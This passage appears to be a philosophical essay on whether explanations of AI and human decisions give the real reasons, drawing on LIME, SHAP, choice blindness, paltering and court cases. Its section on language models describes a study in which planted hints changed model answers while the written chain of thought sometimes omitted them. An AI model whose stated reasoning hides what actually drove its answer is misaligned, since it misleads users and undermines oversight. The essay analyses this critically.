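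Both arguments concern purposes from the table, mainly contesting a decision and getting a different one. On both arguments, it also matters whether people can do these things for themselves. Even if a lender corrected every error on its own initiative, its customers would still have lost some control over their lives.

Neither argument obviously calls for much causal detail. Someone who hopes to apply for a mortgage in three years needs to know what counts for and against her. Buijsman is among those who have proposed that organisations publish a system's goals, how they turned those goals into measurable targets, and how well the system meets them. He thinks this would help people object to a system as a whole. It would be less help to an applicant who accepts the system but thinks it got her case wrong.

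Lazar is concerned more with power than with individual interests. Governments and technology companies use computer systems to govern people, and he argues that citizens must be able to tell whether the right people are using this power in the right way. He imagines a town whose secret computer system picks 100 litter constables and keeps no record of whom it chose. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. Although the town did appoint her, Lazar thinks she has no authority over you because neither of you can establish this.

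On this view, those in power owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person a decision affects. They don't have to explain every decision, but they must be able to if asked. The explanations must let a reasonably competent citizen judge which rules officials applied, what evidence they used, and whether they treated similar cases alike. Lazar's example is Robodebt, an automated scheme in which the Australian government demanded repayment from people it thought had been overpaid benefits. A lawsuit revealed that the scheme relied on averaging people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied, and people could see this fault without understanding a complicated model.

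Lazar says that accountability requires causal explanations, meaning that people must be able to trace what different human beings contributed to an outcome. This requires a good deal of causal history about officials and engineers, but he doesn't think it requires technical explanations of how an opaque model works. His position therefore fits the table well.

Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, opposes a stronger claim, which he attributes mainly to the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, that AI used for high-stakes decisions such as medical ones must be explainable to be legitimate. Da Silva argues that citizens are owed reasons why a society *permits* a medical AI system, and that regulators can provide these by testing whether it is safe and accurate. Such reasons differ from an account of how the system reaches its results. This is a good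 objection to anyone who assumes that legitimacy requires technical explanations. It has less force against Lazar, who doesn't ask for them. He does want to know whether a decision rests on appropriate evidence, though, and a safety test may not reveal that.

### Is it enough that a decision can be justified?

Some philosophers go further and argue that people don't need to know how a system reached its output if they can understand why the decision is right. Suppose a system advises tablets for Ruth, a singing teacher, when her doctor had been leaning towards surgery. He could learn that her occupation carried a lot of weight in the calculation. He would then know something about how the system works, but not whether its advice is right. Or he could learn that even slight hoarseness might end her career. This is a normative reason, which he can weigh himself and which would be just as good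 if the system had reached its advice in some other way.

A second program could therefore build the best case for whatever the first one recommended, and a person would reject the recommendation if that case was weak. Defenders say this would also make decisions fair and open to challenge. If a bank says it refused one customer because their credit score was below 700, but lends to a similar customer with a score of 650, an auditor can catch the inconsistency by comparing the stated reasons, without examining how the system works.

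This seems right for accepting a decision, and it fits the evidence that people benefit from explanations they can check. Lazar objects that showing a decision to be right doesn't show how officials reached it or whether they had the authority to make it. Even if the sugar-tax minister could justify her tax, parliament would still want to know about her husband's company.

The approach also depends on a person actually deciding based on the justification. If a bank clerk considers the stated case and would have refused a weak one, then the stated reasons are *her* reasons, and an applicant who contests them is contesting the basis for the decision. But if she approves whatever appears on her screen, the system has in effect made the decision, and the reasons in the letter played no part in it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had good professional reasons to examine candidates carefully, but they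 did so less when they had a better system.

### Explaining the decision without explaining the system

Robbins thinks much of this debate is misdirected, because whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on who makes it. When his daughter hits her brother, he asks her to explain herself, but when she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why, he doesn't mind. It would be absurd to require children to be explainable in general, and he thinks it is equally misguided to require it of AI. Decisions that could harm someone need reasons, whether a person or an AI makes them.

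Many uses of AI therefore need no explanation. If a program flags a card payment as suspicious, the bank asks the customer whether she made it. Another program listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins reports that it recognises 93 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and does so about 30 seconds sooner. He argues that it can't do harm, because if it misses a case, the patient is no worse off than without it. But he mentions a colleague's worry that operators may stop suspecting a cardiac arrest unless the program reports one. The recruitment study gives some reason to take this worry seriously.

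Robbins argues that systems that learn from examples should not make decisions that need explaining. He reasons that an explanation helps only if someone can tell whether the considerations in it are acceptable. But if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they could write them into an ordinary program with explicit rules and would not need a system that learns.

Buijsman answers that people can often judge reasons even when they can't turn them into rules. Most of us can tell a good driver from a bad one, and say what the bad one did wrong, but nobody can write complete rules for driving. Likewise, a loan officer may recognise a bad reason for refusing a loan without being able to list every good one in advance.

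Buijsman nevertheless ends up close to Robbins. He concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite the difficulties, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. He also accepts that nobody can yet explain the most complicated systems properly, so strictly requiring explanations would rule them out of high-risk work. He therefore requires that people can explain the *final decision*, even if they can't explain a system that supported it. This counts against systems whose output is nearly the same as the decision, such as "refuse this applicant", because the person in charge can only agree or disagree. Systems with other kinds of output could still be used.

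One of his examples is a system that helps doctors diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, and the doctor makes the diagnosis herself from test results she understands. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system independently examined each scan, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either found something suspicious, the woman went for further tests. This saved work and improved detection. At a health insurance company, a system pays claims that score highly enough and passes the rest to an employee, who assesses them without its help. Every rejection therefore comes from a person who can give the customer reasons.

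This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the opaque system still affects people in ways the final reasons may not cover. If only the AI system flagged a woman's scan, the radiologist can't tell her what looked suspicious, and she may spend an anxious week waiting for the results. The insurance employee knows that none of the claims on her desk were approved automatically, which could make her more sceptical of all of them. The doctor can explain a diagnosis of sepsis from the tests she ran, but a patient who turns out to have had something else may ask why nobody tested for it. If nobody did because the system never suggested the test, the doctor's reasons for her diagnosis won't include that fact.

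## Are the reasons given the real ones?

People can be wrong about why they decided something even when they are trying to be honest. Suppose a loan officer refuses an untidy man and writes that his income was too irregular. His income was irregular, and she believes that was her reason. But she would have lent to a well-dressed man with the same income, and she would have refused this man whatever he earned. She has no idea that his appearance influenced her. Her letter is clear and sincere, and it gives a respectable reason, but the reason is not faithful because it isn't what led her to refuse him.

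### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the mental processes behind their own choices. When asked for their reasons, people work out a plausible answer, much as an onlooker would.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed that people can give reasons that aren't the real ones without noticing. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes one of their experiments, in which participants looked at two photographs of faces and picked the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had turned down and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Psychologists call this "choice blindness".

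The experiment shows that people can produce a convincing reason without remembering one they acted on. The loan officer's sincerity is therefore weak evidence that her letter gives her real reasons. But Peters points out that nobody asked the participants to explain their original choice, so the experiment doesn't show that their reasons for that choice would have been false. Choosing between two strangers' faces also leaves little to check, whereas a doctor who recommends an operation usually has notes and scans from before she decided that her reasons can be checked against.

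Doctors may also construct part of their explanations after making a decision. In *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Omar and colleagues note that doctors sometimes have to rely on intuition, and that when they explain a treatment plan, they may fit it into a valid line of reasoning that they did not follow at the time. This is a remark in a position paper, and the team, which included clinicians, gives no data on how often this happens.

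A doctor's explanation can be faithful even if he puts it together afterwards. Ruth's doctor might have thought of surgery as soon as he saw the swelling in her neck, and only then considered her relapse and her windpipe. If a scan showing plenty of room around the windpipe would have changed his advice, then his concern about the windpipe helped produce that advice, even though it didn't prompt his first thought. But if he would have recommended surgery whatever the scan showed, he was citing the windpipe to justify a decision he had already made.

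### Should machines have to do better than people?

If people often misreport their reasons, it may seem unfair to expect more of machines. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics of opaque systems overestimate how transparent people are. It quotes a researcher who says that human credit checkers decide largely in the first few seconds, and that a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance than an unshaven one. The checkers can give reasons, but these don't reveal the mental processes that led to the decision.

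People nevertheless accept such reasons from judges and officials, and Zerilli and colleagues think this is generally right. Someone who has thought for months about a decision will usually explain it in a few sentences, by naming the factor that mattered most and saying why. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of a machine's decisions to take a similar form, which they describe using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance". This means explaining a thing's behaviour as if it had beliefs and goals, as we do when we say a chess program moved its king because it wanted to avoid checkmate. They support a right to an explanation, but they doubt that it should normally cover a system's inner workings.

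*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends a double standard. Its main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. The plane had an automatic system for adjusting its angle. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle, and the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, we could say that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. But this explanation leaves out the design's heavy reliance on a single sensor, which engineers had to know about to make the system safer.

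We sometimes need this kind of explanation for people too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities on a bus, it would be misleading to say that he wanted to insult the other passengers. However, researchers understand too little about the brain to explain most human decisions by how it works. Günther and Kasirzadeh think people bear more responsibility for what programs do, because engineers can often describe how they built a program and can change it. They treat the higher standard as a default that might be set aside if it kept valuable systems out of use. They also mention that people have a right to privacy, which could justify asking less of them than of machines, but they don't develop this point.

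These two positions conflict less than they seem to, since an accident investigator needs to know the design of the plane but a rejected loan applicant doesn't need a plan of the lender's network. Neither argument excuses a lender for giving false reasons. Zerilli and colleagues themselves say that "utility and truth are not the same things." If the untidy man discovered the loan officer's real reason for refusing him, he would have a good complaint against her, and she couldn't defend herself by saying that other loan officers also misunderstand themselves. People's ignorance of their own reasons is grounds for checking them more carefully and doesn't justify checking machines less.

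Some of these checks are also easier with machines. The lender can rerun its system on the same application with a different postcode to see whether the decision changes, but the loan officer can't repeat the first meeting with the untidy man to see whether wearing a suit would have changed the outcome.

### Holding people to their reasons

Peters thinks the argument that people and machines are equally opaque leaves out what happens after someone gives a reason. He imagines a recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of relevant work experience. If she ignores experience in later decisions, her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent, rather than just conclude that experience matters to her on some days and not on others. People learn to expect such criticism, so they try to act in line with the reasons they have given.

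Suppose the recruiter was really put off by the applicant's accent. Her stated reason was false, and nothing she does later can change that. But having said that experience is what counts, she may pay attention to it in her next ten decisions, and then the same reason will be true of those. Peters calls this "mindshaping" because the recruiter seems to be describing her mind but is partly shaping it.

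He finds some support for this in the choice-blindness research. When participants later chose between the same pairs of faces again, they kept picking the face they had given reasons for, not the one they had originally chosen. In another study, Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a political statement and then told some of them, falsely, that their rating applied to the opposite statement. Many didn't notice and defended the opposite view as their own. The change in their views was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

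These results support Peters's claim that giving reasons affects what people do next. They are also slightly alarming, because participants became committed to views an experimenter had given them by a trick.

Methods such as LIME, which fit a simple formula to an opaque system's outputs, do not change the system they explain. In Peters's example, a system that predicts who will commit another crime relies on ethnicity. Ethnicity correlates with age in the records, so the explanation cites age instead. This explanation will predict many of the system's outputs correctly, but it is false and will remain so until a programmer notices. A judge who had given age as her reason could at least try to rely on age in future.

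That would do little for the man she had already jailed because of his ethnicity. It also works only if someone can catch her being inconsistent. Since age and ethnicity are correlated in these records, she could keep relying on ethnicity and still look fairly consistent. Peters argues that people's reports of their reasons must be mostly reliable, because otherwise we would hear many more accusations of inconsistency. But rejected applicants rarely see one another's letters, so there may be nobody able to make the accusation.

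Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than machines, especially in fields such as medicine and law, where colleagues check one another's decisions. He admits that people don't always act in line with the reasons they give, and he knew of no study that had directly compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

Peters also thinks that intuition can be better grounded than it looks. An experienced doctor may be sure of a diagnosis but have forgotten the reasons she learned as a student, even though those reasons shaped her habits. Her inability to explain her judgment doesn't make it arbitrary. But he acknowledges that the same process can turn prejudices into habits. A prejudice may then feel just like expertise to the person who has it.

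People could make a machine conform to some of the reasons it gives. Peters argues that if the explanation fixed every factor in the decision, the opaque system would be redundant and its extra accuracy would be lost. But a lender could fix only some factors, for example by promising applicants that postcodes play no part and removing postcodes from the system. The people who run the system would be making that commitment, and applicants could hold them to it.

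### AI systems that give reasons

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) propose that AI systems should give reasons for their recommendations, as a human adviser would. They imagine Herbert, a personnel manager who is filling a senior position. He puts April, a Black woman, among his top three applicants because she has excellent grades from Yale, speaks a foreign language, and has worked abroad. His company's hiring system ranks her lower without an explanation.

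The system may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected a pattern that Herbert missed, such as that people with April's combination of qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. He can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the system or his own judgment. If he rejects April and the system was biased, he has discriminated against her without being able to know it. In that case, Baum and colleagues think he isn't morally responsible for the discrimination, and perhaps nobody else is either.

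If Herbert knew the system's reasons, he could find out where he and the system disagree. They may disagree about the facts, such as how much work experience April has, or they may agree about the facts but treat them differently. In one version of the story, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system stops counting the degree in April's favour and counts the bribe against her, as a sign that she lacks integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, ignores the degree too, but he thinks her rich and well-connected family would be useful to the company.

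Hearing that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe wouldn't help Herbert much. That is true, but he still wouldn't know whether the bribe only cancelled the value of the degree or also counted against her. He agrees with the first judgment but rejects the second. An account of what would have changed a decision can therefore be faithful and still leave out how the decision-maker treated a fact.

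Hiring systems don't have motives in the ordinary sense. Baum and colleagues call a piece of information a system's motivating reason if it plays a certain role in determining the output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. The explanation must use information that actually contributed to the output. It should name only the most relevant pieces and show how strongly each one counted and in which direction.

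Baum and colleagues admit that finding an opaque system's reasons will be difficult. The system may not contain anything like a process of reasoning, or the process may be spread over so many parts that nobody can find it. Even if people found it, they might not understand it. But Baum and colleagues argue that people's reasons are also rough approximations of complicated processes. They suggest building a simpler system that makes nearly the same recommendations in similar cases, and taking the reasons from that.

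This raises the problem with age and ethnicity again. The simpler system might agree with the original about April and everyone like her while using different information. Herbert would then have clear reasons, but they would explain the simpler system's decision rather than the original's.

Graff (2025) rejects the whole idea in a reply, *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, which considers two families of views about what it is to explain something by a reason. On the first, which includes Davidson's, reasons are causes or dispositions of the person who acts. But a person also has to see a motivating reason as counting in favour of what she does, and Graff thinks it is unclear how anything inside an opaque system could amount to seeing a reason this way.

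On the second family of views, a reason shows why the decision seemed good to the decision-maker. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions accurately, and the decision-maker must have concerns and beliefs that we can recognise. If we ask Herbert why a rich family matters, he can tell us about the contacts he hopes to gain. If we ask why a lender's network penalises a postcode, LIME can give us only the size of the penalty. Graff concludes that explainable AI is better thought of as giving other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones. Calling them reasons may lead people to expect too much and perhaps to rely on the systems too heavily.

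Philosophers still disagree about this. Baum, Schlüter and colleagues argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that it can be appropriate to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. They start from the premise that we use these systems because they work so well for us.

Graff's first objection shows that the functional definition doesn't clearly distinguish reasons from mere causes. Under that definition, even a postcode penalty that came from wrongly joined databases would count as the system's *reason* for refusing someone.

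But Herbert may not need to settle the matter. If the system did rank April lower because people with her qualifications tend to leave early, he can use this information whether we call it a reason or a cause, and he can decide whether it is a good reason to reject her. He would be wrong, though, to conclude from the word "reason" that the system had weighed her ambition against her talent, as a thoughtful colleague might.

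### The wrong kind of reason

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) make the related complaint that explanations produced after the fact are presented as giving motivating reasons but give at most normative ones.

If a bank refuses Steve a loan and uses LIME to explain why, LIME produces a formula that would also have refused him. Another customer, Stacey, would get a different formula, because each one approximates the bank's model only for similar customers, just as a straight line follows a curve closely only near the point where they touch. Babic and colleagues regard the explanation Steve gets as a rationalisation of his refusal.

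They say much the same about SHAP, another popular method, which borrows a rule for dividing up the results of cooperation. Suppose Alice and Bob share a taxi that costs 20 dollars. If Alice orders it, her ride costs 10 dollars and adding Bob costs another 10. If Bob orders it, his ride costs 15 dollars, because he has a worse customer rating, and adding Alice costs 5. The rule averages what each person adds:

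- Alice: (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.50 dollars
- Bob: (15 + 10) / 2 = 12.50 dollars

SHAP divides a model's output among the factors in a decision, much as passengers might divide a taxi fare. The split may be fair, but it doesn't show how the taxi company calculates its prices, or how the model produces its output.

Babic and colleagues also doubt that these methods provide even normative reasons. If Tom wants to know why he is so low on a kidney waiting list, a list of weights won't show that his position is fair, because fitting a formula doesn't involve moral reasoning. They think people should justify the decision themselves, by considering things like how badly each patient needs a kidney and how likely the transplant is to succeed.

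They compare this to an appeal court. An appeal judge examines the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and doesn't try to discover what really motivated the trial judge. The trial judge may have wanted to protect wetlands, for example, but that doesn't affect whether he interpreted a law about "navigable waters" correctly.

This is a good way to review whether a decision was right. But Babic and colleagues concede that it would matter if the trial judge had taken a bribe, and they treat this as an extreme exception. The loan officer's letter to the untidy man is a more ordinary exception. An appeal court might find nothing wrong with refusing people who have irregular incomes, and so it would miss the real reason he was refused.

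A lender can honestly give normative reasons if it labels them as such. It can say "Here is why we think this refusal was right" without claiming anything about how the system reached the decision. But if it says "We refused you because of your missed payments", it is making such a claim and should find out whether it is true.

Babic and colleagues are also too pessimistic about after-the-fact methods, because the bank can use the original system to test what LIME's formula suggests before telling Steve anything.

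### What language models write about their own answers

Unlike a list of weights, the text that a language model writes can look exactly like a person's reasons. If a user asks a chatbot why it recommended one applicant over another, it will usually produce a fluent paragraph. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that such text is not really an explanation because it doesn't accurately reflect the process that produced the answer.

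Many newer models also write out steps *before* they answer, which researchers call a "chain of thought". A model might list relevant facts, make an assumption, and revise that assumption after finding a problem. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, explain that these steps give the model more room for computation and make its answers more accurate. The model uses the steps it has written to produce its final answer, so they are among the causes of that answer.

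However, written reasoning can help cause an answer without accurately describing the other causes. Lack and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. The researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. They found that the reasoning sometimes left it out.

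A reader of that reasoning is in the same position as the applicant whose letter omits her postcode. Every step may be correct, but something missing from the text changed the answer.

This kind of test is better at revealing unfaithful reasoning than at proving that reasoning is faithful. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the hint, but a model that mentions the hint may still leave out influences that nobody planted, such as an applicant's name. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may report hints more or less often.

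Users often see even less of a model's reasoning than the researchers did. According to Lack and colleagues, companies may hide the full chain of thought and show a summary by a smaller model, or only a label such as "analysing". The summary can misrepresent the written steps, and those steps may not reflect what produced the answer.

Can we at least hold a language model to the reasons it gives, as colleagues can hold the recruiter to hers? In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that people take on commitments when they give reasons. Someone who then says something incompatible with her reason has to withdraw one or the other. Muhammad applies this standard to one short answer from the model Claude Sonnet, about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and asks whether the model is giving reasons or only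 producing text that resembles them.

Peters's argument can't be applied to language models unchanged, because he was writing about explanation methods that have no effect on the system they explain. A language model's earlier text, however, influences what it writes next. If a model writes that experience matters most, its later answers in that conversation may well follow the same criterion. But the next conversation starts without that text unless something carries it over. Colleagues would soon object if a recruiter changed her criteria with every applicant, but two applicants assessed by a chatbot in separate conversations might never find out that it gave them incompatible reasons.

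Lack and colleagues focus mainly on how people interpret the written steps. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble the way a careful person thinks, so readers may take them as a sign that the system understands the subject. Many people also believe that computers are more objective than humans and know more. Lack and colleagues argue that this belief, combined with the apparent understanding, makes the system seem like an authority. Apparent understanding wouldn't be enough by itself, since we don't defer to everyone who can think. Someone who has seen a model reason fluently about pneumonia may then trust it with a rare disease that nobody has tested it on. The paper makes an argument and reviews other people's studies, but it doesn't report a new experiment.

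They recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons. This seems too strict, because it matters what someone wants the reasons for. If a model writes out a mathematical proof, a reader who can follow it can check each step, however the model found the answer. Herbert can't check a hiring recommendation this way. A model could write an impeccable case for rejecting April, based entirely on facts about her experience, even though it would have recommended a man with the same experience.

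## When does simplifying become concealing?

A human recruiter could write the same case against April, picking only true facts, to keep her from suspecting that being a woman counted against her. Another might write a short letter because short letters are easier to follow. Both would leave things out, and April couldn't tell from the letters alone which recruiter was hiding something.

### Five things an explainer can do

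Ruth's doctor told her much less than he knew when he advised surgery on her thyroid. An explainer in his position can do any of the following:

- *Omit detail that makes no difference.* The name of the antibodies in Ruth's blood doesn't affect her choice between surgery and tablets.
- *Idealise.* He might compare her thyroid to a boiler with a broken thermostat. This isn't literally true, but it helps her see why her heart races.
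- *Omit something material.* He might never mention the tablets.
- *Mislead with true statements.* Ruth asks whether she could go back on the tablets, and he replies, "You took them for eighteen months and the illness came back." This is true, but it came back because she stopped, and the tablets would work for as long as she took them.
- *State a false reason.* He might say that the swelling is pressing on her windpipe when the scan shows plenty of room and he really wants the fee.

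The boiler comparison is as untrue as the false reason, but Ruth knows it is only a comparison. It could still do harm later if it makes her think surgery has ended her illness, so that she doesn't mention the illness to her midwife. Whether an idealisation is harmless therefore depends on what the listener does with it.

Long explanations can hide things too. Yampolskiy notes that an adult can give a child an answer so technical that she thinks she has an explanation but has no chance of understanding it. A lender could similarly hide a postcode penalty on the ninth page of a list of a hundred factors.

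### Is misleading someone better than lying to her?

In January 1998, an interviewer asked President Bill Clinton about Monica Lewinsky, and he answered, "There is not a sexual relationship." The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made his answer true. Many people think a speaker who avoids saying anything false behaves better than a liar. One argument for this is that the listener shares responsibility because she draws the false conclusion herself.

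The philosopher Jennifer Saul disagrees in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). In one of her examples, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a severe peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks whether the food is safe, he says truthfully that he didn't put any peanuts in. Saul thinks it would be absurd to say that George behaved even slightly better because he avoided a lie. She makes an exception for settings such as courtrooms, where the opposing lawyer's job is to ask follow-up questions.

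A rejected loan applicant has no such lawyer. If the lender gives her two reasons, she will assume they mattered most, because people normally say what is relevant. Her assumption is reasonable, and the lender is relying on it.

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied how people use and judge "paltering", which means using true statements to give a false impression. Of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52 per cent said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, while 21 per cent said they told outright lies. About a third thought they were being honest when they paltered, compared with 5 per cent when they lied.

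Researchers have since accused one of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the data for this paper, three of her four co-authors say she helped collect data only for the survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. So the experiments don't seem to rely on data she collected.

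In one of these experiments, 80 students each played a landowner negotiating with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The buyer planned to build shops or offices on the land, which made it worth far more to them. When the student asked about these plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or said, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

| What the buyer did | Sellers who realised the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept | Buyer's honesty, once sellers knew the truth (1 to 7) |
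|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Paltered | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lied | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

Paltering misled the students about as well as lying did and cost them nearly as much. They rated the palterers as slightly more honest than the liars, but the difference was not statistically significant. With fewer than 30 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. However, a larger online study also found no significant difference in ratings of how unethical the two kinds of buyer were.

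Palterers judge themselves more kindly than their counterparts do. In another experiment, 98 pairs of people negotiated online. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, but the sellers rated it at 2.8. Following the researchers' instructions may have made the buyers feel less responsible, which could explain some of the gap.

These ratings show how people judge paltering, and people can be wrong about morality. But the students who heard a misleading truth ended up with the same false belief as those who heard a lie, and they lost about as much money. It is hard to see why the deception would be much less wrong because the buyer's statement was true. A doctor who misleads Ruth about the tablets with a true statement wrongs her about as much as if he had lied.

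Paltering is worse than lying in one respect, because the victim will find it harder to prove. If the doctor lies about Ruth's windpipe, another surgeon can look at the scan and contradict him. If he says only that her illness came back after she took the tablets, her medical records will confirm that it did.

Omitting something material is often less serious, because the listener can still ask about it. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people negotiated over a computer with a faulty hard drive. Sellers never mentioned the fault unless asked, but a direct question made them much more likely to admit it. A palterer appears to answer the question, so the listener stops asking. People seem to recognise this difference. When 255 people imagined paltering while selling a car with engine trouble, they judged themselves more harshly if the buyer had asked about the engine.

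But someone who doesn't know about the tablets can't ask about them. Ruth relies on her doctor to mention them, so his silence could harm her as much as a lie. How much we should blame him depends largely on why he was silent. Forgetting to mention them is careless, while keeping quiet because he expects her to choose them makes her decision for her.

### Hiding a cancer diagnosis

Doctors used to withhold even the diagnosis from cancer patients. When Donald Oken surveyed American doctors in 1961, 90 per cent preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Novack and colleagues (1979), in *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, sent the same questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97 per cent preferred to tell.

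Most of the staff didn't reply, and those who believed in telling patients may have been more likely to reply. But even if everyone who didn't reply had preferred not to tell, about 37 per cent of the whole group would have favoured telling, compared with at most 10 per cent in 1961.

A doctor who tells a cancer patient that she has an ulcer hides the diagnosis without making it any simpler. "You have cancer" is just as short and plain, and she doesn't need to know any biology to see that it might affect her plans. Claiming that she couldn't understand the diagnosis is therefore a poor excuse for hiding it.

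The argument that she couldn't bear the truth is more serious, and many doctors seem to have believed it. According to CancerNetwork, doctors who withheld diagnoses thought they were doing what was best for their patients. But years before Oken's survey, Time magazine reported that two doctors had questioned 100 people with cancer, and 89 preferred to know. Most were speaking from experience, since 85 of the 100 said they already knew they had cancer. However, people devastated by the news may have been less willing to answer questions.

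Doctors in both surveys said their policy came mainly from clinical experience, but experience can hardly have shown both that patients should be told and that they shouldn't. A doctor who never tells his patients the news never sees how they cope with it, so he can go on thinking they couldn't bear it. Novack concluded that doctors were still relying on emotional personal conviction rather than properly designed studies.

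Silence also spared doctors an unpleasant conversation. *Talking to patients about cancer*, a 1996 editorial in the *BMJ*, points out that patients don't necessarily want what is comfortable for clinicians. It cites the French physician Samuel de Sorbière, who considered telling patients the truth in 1672 but thought it might seriously jeopardise medical practice and wouldn't catch on.

It is also difficult to hide a diagnosis by omission alone. A woman who needs an operation will ask what it is for. Her doctor then has to tell her, mislead her or lie, so a decision to say nothing can easily turn into something worse.

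Doctors still shouldn't force a diagnosis on everyone. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995) found that Korean American and Mexican American participants were more likely than others to want their families to make medical decisions. It recommended that doctors ask patients whether they want to receive information and make their own decisions. A patient who says "Tell my daughter instead" knows there is news and has chosen not to hear it, whereas the doctors in Oken's survey preferred to make that choice for their patients.

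### A contrived reason for a census question

Governments can also hide their reasons. In 2018, the US Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said that the Department of Justice had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Government experts predicted that the census would undercount the population by about 6.5 million people as a result, because many immigrants would refuse to take part. According to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, the undercount could have reduced the Democrats' representation in Congress and changed where the government spent hundreds of billions of dollars.

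States, cities and other groups sued, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The court held that the Constitution and the Census Act allowed Ross to ask about citizenship. But it voted five to four to send the decision back to his department because the evidence did not match his explanation.

In a passage reprinted in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Commerce Department had gone "to great lengths" to get the Department of Justice, or any other willing agency, to request the citizenship question. He concluded that the only reason Ross had stated "seems to have been contrived". *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, summarises the ruling as finding that this reason was reasonable and reasonably explained, but not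 genuine.

An acceptable justification was therefore not enough. This is a problem for Babic and colleagues' comparison with an appeal court, which ignores a judge's real motives. Justice Samuel Alito took a position close to theirs in the census case, writing that courts had no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons".

Leaving some reasons unstated is different from inventing one. Roberts accepted that agencies may typically have unstated reasons as well as stated ones. He objected because the only stated reason seemed to be invented. According to The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019), he wrote that agencies must give "genuine justifications" that courts and the public can scrutinise. Scrutinising an invented reason is pointless. If Ross's critics had proved that the data wouldn't help minority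 voters, they would have refuted a reason that hadn't led to his decision.

Roberts's standard still allows concealment. If enforcing the Voting Rights Act had been a real but minor reason for an official's decision, he could have truthfully cited it and omitted the main one. The public would then have been as badly off as the applicant whose lender mentions her short credit history but not her postcode.

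The government later dropped the question from the 2020 census, and the Congressional Research Service (2019) thought this had probably ended the remaining legal challenges.

### Can the demand for reasons make things worse?

In her 2002 Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill warned that people who know that everything they write will become public may "massage the truth" or write something bland. On this view, demanding openness from officials and experts can lead them to deceive the public.

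Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts often have reasons that only other experts can assess, and that some of their skill is hard to put into words. An experienced paediatrician can see at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention, from its skin tone, movements and eye contact. If she has to justify herself to people without her training, she will feel pressure to offer a reason they can follow, whether or not it was her actual reason.

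One of Nguyen's examples is the National Endowment for the Arts, an American agency that funds the arts. Members of Congress accused it of mishandling money because the plays it supported had sold few tickets. Nguyen describes three ways in which experts may respond to this kind of pressure:

- They may *deceive* the public. Officials could fund a play because it is brilliant but write that they expect it to be popular.
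- They may *limit* what they do. If anyone can check the ticket sales, the officials might consider only plays that will sell reasonably well, then choose the best of those.
- They may let the public reason *guide* them, and simply fund whatever will sell the most tickets.

O'Neill worried that demanding explanations leads to deception, but Nguyen thinks it does more damage to expertise by guiding the decisions themselves. Officials who respond by choosing plays for their ticket sales can give a short, clear and completely faithful account of their reasons, but those reasons are worse than the ones they would otherwise have used.

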